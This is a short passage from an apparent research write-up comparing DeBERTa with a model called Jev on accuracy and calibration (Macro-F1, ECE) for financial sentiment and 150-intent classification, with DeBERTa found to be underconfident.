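A more accurate model can still give less calibrated probabilities. On financial sentiment, DeBERTa needed at most 500 labels to overtake Jev in Macro-F1, but its ECE was 2.2 points higher than Jev's even after training on all 3,090. With 2,500 labels for the 150 intents, DeBERTa was right 82% of the time, but its average confidence was only 32%. The researchers suspect their training schedule stopped too early for tasks with so many classes.
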